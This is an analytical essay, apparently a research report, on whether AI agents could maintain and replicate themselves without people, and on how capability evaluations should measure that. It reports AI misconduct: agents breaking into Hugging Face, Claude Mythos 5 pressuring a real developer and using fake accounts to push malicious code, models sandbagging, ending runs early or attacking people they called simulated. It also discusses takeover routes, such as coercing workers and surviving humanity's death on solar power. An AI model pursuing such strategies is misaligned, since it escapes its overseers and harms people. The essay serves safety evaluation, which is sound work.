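The table is too pessimistic about some of these failures, which would clear after a reset, but it also ignores wear, which may make it too optimistic overall. Tom's Hardware reported a claim by an unnamed Alphabet specialist that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, but couldn't verify the person's identity. Goedecke, a blogger, cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business, in February 2026, that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Both companies have a commercial reason to say their chips last, but their statements are still better evidence than an anonymous quotation.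 *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) estimates that the chips last five to ten years, but adds that they may stop being worth running after three to five. A runaway agent might still use chips that are too slow to be profitable for a company.

Even in the table's worst case, about half the hardware would still work after a year. But the calculation assumes that the electricity and cooling keep working, and people maintain those too.

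### Robots in the server room

Robots have started to do some of the easier repairs. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and push loose parts back into place. They are slower than people and work under supervision, and Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that one of Nvidia's newer systems needs. Its inventory robots have grayscale cameras, so they can't tell a red indicator light from a green one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution." Microsoft Research, which is developing robots that handle and clean fiber-optic connections, says hardware repairs by technicians can take many hours or days.

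AI agents can also train the robots. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents pairs of robot arms and let them improve the arms' control programs by trial and error. One task was to seat a GPU in its socket on a motherboard. The agents achieved a high success rate using notes that agents had made on an earlier task.

That is very close to a real repair, but the researchers had made the task easier. People helped set up each task, an arm had up to eight retries, and attempts began with the arm already in position for the hard part. In a data center, the robot would also have to find the right server, open it and remove the old card without damaging anything nearby. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, all three agents succeeded in simulation but two failed with real arms.

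### Self-sufficient AI

AI systems that could replace their own GPUs would still need a supply of new ones. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a leader of METR's study of rogue deployments, defined a milestone that includes the whole supply chain in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A *self-sufficient AI population* is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. The robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine very pure quartz, turn it into chips and build places to house them. Later they would need new materials and new technology as the old sources ran out.

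Under this definition, it isn't enough that AI could learn to do these jobs. If people were still running the power plants when they died, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid. Cotra expects the time between AI being able to learn these jobs and actually doing them to be short, because AI companies and chip makers will hurry to automate whatever they can. She thinks the milestone might come within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

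*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, whose estimates differ by decades. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but these aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because their software is poor, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem as well. Robots can dance fairly easily, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it, and they wear out quickly. Lee once reported on sidewalk delivery robots that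 worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later they weren't, and he suspects repair costs and thin profits were part of the reason. He expects a gap of 10 to 20 years between the first robot with a human's abilities and the hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones that would replace people.

Repair matters so much because robots would have to repair one another. Suppose a robot works for seven days before it breaks, and another robot needs two days to fix it. Repairs then take up 29% of the robots' work, which is wasteful but sustainable. If each repair took eight days, the fleet would shrink whatever its initial size.

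Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that workers carry in their heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things like which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these jobs, because chips are scarce and automation would be profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error, though badly at first.

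The first answer is convincing for chip factories, where the most money is at stake, but less so for the thousands of less lucrative jobs in their supply chains. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where robots might do 99% of the work but a person would still have to do the last 1%. He expects companies to keep hiring people for that 1% because it will be cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays and code at about the same time.

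Lee's examples are good evidence that robot businesses grow slowly when people do the engineering. Cotra assumes that much more intelligent AI will do a lot of that work, and perhaps invent something quite different, such as tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves. So the two could agree about today's robots and still make forecasts that differ by decades. Both would watch how many humanoid robots factories make and how good the robots' hands are. Lee would also watch what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair.

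### People who would do the work anyway

An AI system that needs people can still be a threat, because people may go on meeting its needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. They do it for pay, and most don't know what is running on the machines they look after. If a power supply fails, a technician gets a repair ticket and replaces the part. At Microsoft, software already diagnoses the fault and opens the ticket, and the cloud division's software takes the faulty machine out of use and moves the customer to a healthy one. An AI agent renting a server there could benefit from this without persuading or deceiving anyone about the repair.

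We have seen this kind of unwitting help before. The Conficker worm ran for years on computers that their owners powered and repaired, and OpenAI supplied the processors for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. (People who know that a system is harmful may keep it running too, if it makes them money.)

This dependence gives people a way to stop the system. Nothing an agent does in software can keep a server running once someone has cut its power. But that person has to know which machine to unplug, so this protection depends on our ability to find the agent.

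Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still needing people for important physical tasks, just as rulers have always depended on farmers. Lee agrees that a society in which AI made the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carried them out would be possible a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this would take far more than a thousand people. The number matters because an AI might control a few hundred workers with threats and a few willing helpers, but it could hardly coerce tens of millions in secret.

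### An AI that killed everyone

Dependence on people limits an AI much more if it would kill them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied in a post that both sides can lose. People run the power plants and make the spare parts, and GPUs last five to seven years by the post's estimate. The supply chain for new ones has only a few key companies at each step, spread around the world. An AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would therefore probably doom itself.

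The post considers the objection that such an AI could work out how to do all this on its own. It might, but it couldn't be confident without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. If it tested them first, by making semiconductors or running its own power grid, people would notice more easily than if it were lying about its goals. This reply is weaker if Cotra is right about the next ten years, because companies would be openly automating chip factories and power plants, and the AI would get practice through normal business.

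Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the people it needed until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts replies that these people are numerous and scattered, so winning them all over would be harder than winning over a small group. That would make them harder to enslave, but most would keep doing the jobs they already have without being persuaded. The AI would still have to put off killing them until it could replace them.

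An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts acknowledges this, noting that some people commit murder-suicide. But an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize everything and kill everyone.

A reader commented that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks partial solutions. One might be to start small. The electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks of everyone's death, but millions of solar panels and idle chips would remain. A few copies of an AI with working robots might run on them for years while learning to make more. Today's robots almost certainly couldn't do this. So the argument is strong for AI systems like today's, if they want to survive and judge their own abilities correctly, but it will weaken as robots improve.

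### How long the protection lasts

While people work as usual, hardware failures barely limit an AI system, because few servers break in any given month and technicians repair those that do. A harm that takes hours or weeks, like the break-in at Hugging Face, is over before hardware wears out. If technicians stayed away from a data center but the power stayed on, the system could run for months and probably for years. The need for human maintenance reliably rules out only plans in which AI systems outlive the people who maintain them.

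Even that protection will more likely than not be gone by 2036 on Cotra's forecast, and has an even chance of lasting until about 2076 on Lee's. It would start to weaken well before either date, as AI systems come to need fewer people.

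## How capability evaluations should count self-maintenance

A test of self-maintenance matters only if somebody acts on the result. AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and commit them to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model has those abilities. In 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic counted the ability to survive and self-replicate as one of these abilities. Neither does now, although AI agents have become much better at copying models onto new machines.

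### From threshold to research topic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated "model autonomy" at one of four levels. A model reached the highest, Critical, if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The company committed to stop developing any model that remained at Critical even with safeguards in place.

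In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI split model autonomy into three abilities. Self-improvement became a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures before major releases and must have safeguards for. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and long-range autonomy became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which don't hold up a release.

OpenAI's reason was that its threat models for ARA, its accounts of how the ability would lead to severe harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature". Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI added that ARA could become a tracked category later.

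Outside reviewers disagreed about the change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that a company is bound to fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. The objection has some merit, because threat modelers have to guess what a capable opponent would do. But a threshold also needs a test, and nobody had a good test of survival in 2025.

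The research category is also narrow, covering only replication that causes severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories, one of which is cybersecurity. An agent that survives by breaking into other people's computers therefore falls under cybersecurity. Palisade's agents and the laboratory worm both spread that way. This leaves the research category mostly with agents that rent their servers and pay for them, honestly or by fraud.

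The cybersecurity threshold did slow OpenAI down in 2026. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating in September. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework, so ARA's place in it may change again.

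Anthropic's 2023 policy made signs of self-replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, Anthropic downgraded the trigger to a "checkpoint" in late 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds in February 2026. When Anthropic introduced the checkpoint, it said a model reaching it would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically trigger stricter ones.

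Only Anthropic's second rule change came while Palisade's scores were rising, so the dates don't support the article's accusation that both companies relaxed their rules in "near-perfect lockstep" with the rise. Palisade's series starts with a model from May 2025, a month after OpenAI's change and several months after Anthropic's first one. A fairer criticism is that neither company restored its threshold after Palisade's later results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke into a machine and started another company's model there.

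Self-maintenance still matters indirectly in Anthropic's assessments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threats that the company's August 2026 report covers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Under misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. A model that nobody could remove would presumably be an irreversible threat.

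Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its May 2024 framework had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level, though it covered models that might undermine human control. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess four risks, including loss of control. It lists self-replication among the abilities to consider, but lets developers set their own thresholds.

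### What a pass or a fail would tell us

Like some medical tests, a test of self-maintenance can be better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming it. Suppose that 10% of models like the one being tested could sustain independent harm, and that 5% of these capable models fail the test, compared with 80% of incapable ones. A model that fails would then have less than a 1% chance of being capable, while a model that passes would have about a 35% chance. Some incapable models pass because every test leaves something out. For example, an agent might outlast a laboratory's removal team but not the police.

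Now suppose that a poor test is just as hard for incapable models, but that 40% of capable models fail it too. The testers may have given them bad tools, or the models may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. For 1,000 models, these would be the results:

| Result | Capable models | Incapable models | Chance that a model with this result is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
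| Fails the good test | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |
| Passes the good test | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| Fails the poor test | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Passes the poor test | 60 | 180 | 25% |

Failing the good test cuts the odds that a model is capable by a factor of 16, while passing raises them by a factor of 4.75, so a fail is more informative. About two-thirds of the models that pass couldn't sustain independent harm. Failing the poor test halves the odds and passing triples them, so a pass is more informative on that test.

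With these numbers, the two results are equally informative when 20% of capable models fail. Anyone who wants to use a failed test as reassurance therefore has to show that a capable model would rarely fail it.

Repeating a poor test may not help. If each failure had an independent cause, three in a row would lower the chance that the model is capable from 10% to 1.4%. But a model that holds back once will probably hold back every time, and the same bad tools will make it fail every time. The chance then stays close to 5.3%, the figure after one failure, however often the testers repeat the test.

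### Models that suspect a test

Tests probably don't draw out everything a model can do. On RepliBench, models sometimes skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or ended a run early despite instructions not to. A model that skips a step scores the same as one that can't do it, and AISI warned that such behavior could distort the results.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. The figure therefore means that a model with a reason to hide abilities would usually have had the chance, but it doesn't show that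 Mythos 5.2 was hiding any.

A better measure would be how often the suspicion changes what a model does. In November, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's own figures for this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to read the models' internal states during behavioral audits, and an AI judge had scored whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. By that scoring, awareness did so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the behavior changed, or in which direction.

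A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise its score on a self-maintenance test as well as lower it, so the direction of the effect matters a great deal. Some RepliBench models refused to continue after noticing that their surroundings were simulated. Claude Mythos 5 did roughly the opposite in a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressured a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, to approve harmful code.

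Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

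That is sound advice about behavior, and it applies even more strongly to ability. An agent that survives a removal attempt has shown that it can, even if it believed the situation wasn't real. A failure to survive needs more checking. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or greater awareness of tests. Evaluators would face the same uncertainty if a new model did worse than its predecessor at staying online.

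OpenAI's framework has partial remedies. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best agent software available, and may train the model further if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. If a model may be sandbagging, the framework calls for either a method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get from the model.

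Testers can also compare an agent's results on related tasks. If it finishes software projects that would take a person a day but can't restart a crashed server, something is probably wrong with the test. Testers could then repeat the test, describing the same job as routine maintenance for a customer. A much higher score the second time would suggest that the agent had been unwilling to do the job, although it could still hold back both times.

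### When weakness is the main safeguard

Evaluators already rely on models' limited abilities for reassurance about misalignment. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

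They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised one of its own risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing the cyberattacks its models carried out during tests.

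The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They considered many kinds of harm from within the company, so the review isn't a finding about self-maintenance. But it rests on an inability argument, so it depends on how well anyone can measure what the models can't do.

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its capabilities from these tasks. The model still misread some detailed instructions and misjudged which information mattered in an open-ended research task. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark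 scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a small number of its own tests.

Both assessments covered AI research, which has many more ready-made tests than survival does. If METR couldn't set an upper bound on a model's research ability by testing alone, setting a convincing one on self-maintenance will probably be harder.

Measuring how models tend to behave wouldn't remove the difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Until better methods exist, much of the reassurance has to come from imperfect tests of ability.

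### How much forecasters would change their minds

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published a study that brought together 22 people to examine why experts disagree about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent track records, put it at 0.12%.

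The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that an AI system could replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

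The 5% figure for one of the best questions they could find is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each one seemed. A positive result could therefore matter much more to the participants than 5% suggests. If a finding has a one-in-ten chance and would halve a 20-point gap, while the opposite finding would change nothing, the question closes the gap by one point, or 5%, on average.

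Self-maintenance alone probably wouldn't settle the argument. A skeptic might doubt that a surviving agent would want to hurt anyone, or might expect people to get rid of it eventually. A concerned expert might expect a catastrophe from AI systems that never leave the company that made them.

The question was vague. An AI might avoid being shut down by paying several cloud companies to run copies of it, each able to restart the others. Or it might have to break into private computing clusters and stay hidden there, which would take a team of skilled people. These require very different levels of ability, so two forecasters could give different answers only because they had different scenarios in mind. In early 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not sustain a large one against a determined company. That would make the answer to a demanding version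 of the question "no", but it is much weaker evidence about a few paid copies that nobody is looking for.

### Designing a better test

In a more useful test, the testers would put an agent on a small network they own, give it some money and a job, and regularly introduce ordinary faults. A team would then try to remove the agent, and the main result would be how long it lasted.

Testers should run a simple script under the same conditions as the agent, to restart crashed programs and restore backups. Without this comparison, nobody could tell how much of the agent's survival was due to the model and how much to an easy network. Even a trivial baseline can do well; in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a machine that did nothing would have come third. Suppose half of the scripts were gone after four days and half of the agents after nine. If the daily risk was constant, an agent would have about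 a 10% chance of lasting a month and a script about 0.6%.

Evaluations should publish a separate score for each self-maintenance ability, because an average can hide the one weakness that would stop an agent. An agent that scores 90% each on obtaining money, setting up on new machines and fixing faults, but 10% on resisting removal, averages 70%. If it needs all four abilities and the chances are independent, it succeeds about 7% of the time. Multiplying the scores can also mislead, because an agent can sometimes copy itself instead of repairing itself. If either would do, an agent that succeeds at copying 90% of the time and at repair 10% of the time has a 91% chance of success, again assuming independence. Evaluators should therefore state which abilities can replace which before combining scores.

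Component tests take fewer resources than end-to-end tests and give earlier warning. If an agent's chance of completing each of four steps rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of completing the whole sequence rises from 6% to 41%. At 6%, a few end-to-end runs could easily all fail, while component scores of 50% would already be worrying. But only an end-to-end run can show whether an agent notices a problem that nobody has pointed out, or recovers from its own earlier mistake.

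Showing that an agent can't complete the whole sequence also takes many end-to-end runs. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. If each run lasted a month, few organizations could do that many. A sensible compromise is to test the components often and run the whole sequence when the agent does well on them. Testers could also start some runs partway through, to see whether an agent that fails the first step could complete later ones. When AISI published RepliBench, it listed end-to-end tests with realistic security as future work and named ControlArena, its simulation of an AI company's own systems, as a first step.

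Testing an agent without human help is the right way to assess an independent threat, but the agent may score zero because of one small obstacle. AISI noted that failing an identity check would be a serious barrier for a model without human accomplices, and expected later models to do much better at it. Testers could therefore provide help whenever an agent gets stuck, and record what it needed and how often. An agent that needs an engineer every afternoon is not close to independent, but one that needs a single phone verification code a month is, because it might find somebody willing to sell it the code.

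Unless an opponent actively tries to remove the system, a test measures repair and provides little evidence about self-defense. Testers should use several opponents, because surviving each one supports a different conclusion.

| Opponent in the test | What surviving it would suggest |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary faults | The agent could last while nobody was looking for it |
| A hosting company's automatic checks | A small operation might go on for some time |
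| A skilled team that knows the agent is there | People would need a large effort to remove it |

If the agent relies on a company's model, the team should also be able to close the agent's account, because the company could do so in reality. An agent with its own copy of the weights needs a separate test.

Removal tests are themselves risky, because the agent that does best would also be the hardest to stop if it escaped. Realistic test conditions increase the risk. UK AISI gave the agents in its July test internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a few used it against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring.

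A sealed network of simulated companies is safer, but a model is more likely to recognize it as a test. Testers could reduce this tradeoff, though not eliminate it, by using real server software and realistic records inside a sealed network, with a power switch that no program on the network can reach. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. Developers should also keep these tests out of training, since training a model to score well would mean training it to resist removal.

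### Acting on the result, and testing again

A developer can use a model's well-established failure at self-maintenance as one part of a safety argument. OpenAI's framework already lists the lack of "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm" among the possible reasons to think a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. But the developer would have to specify the harm, since a break-in may take only two days.

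A pass should lead to stronger safeguards, but not always the same ones. Self-maintenance mostly makes a model's other dangerous abilities more harmful, so it should count for more in a model that is also very good at hacking than in one that can do little damage. OpenAI's treatment of long-range autonomy is a reasonable example to follow. When a model is rated High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI's framework requires the company to report on its safeguards against misalignment. If the model had also passed a removal test, the company could require further measures, such as tighter security for the weights or practice at closing every account and revoking every credential an agent might hold.

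This would also avoid penalizing defensive skills. A model that patches servers well would face few extra restrictions if it stops when its owner tells it to and has no dangerous abilities. A single threshold for self-maintenance would treat that model much like one that is skilled at hacking and can keep running while people try to find it and shut it down.

A result needs a date because it can quickly become obsolete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the four weeks ending March 16, but METR published it in May, when the companies had had two more months to improve their agents. If a model survives only a quarter as long as it would need to, and survival time doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, newer models would close the gap in just over seven months. Nobody has measured how fast survival time is improving, so a developer should test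 each new model and retest whenever better agent software comes out.

The test also becomes less informative as models improve. If only 30% of the incapable models failed, while 5% of the capable ones still did, a pass would raise the original 10% to just 13%. Testers would then need stronger opponents to learn much from a pass.

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights need the widest safety margin, because they can't restrict the model after a bad result. Their pre-release tests should allow for several years of improvements in agent software and for further training by outsiders.
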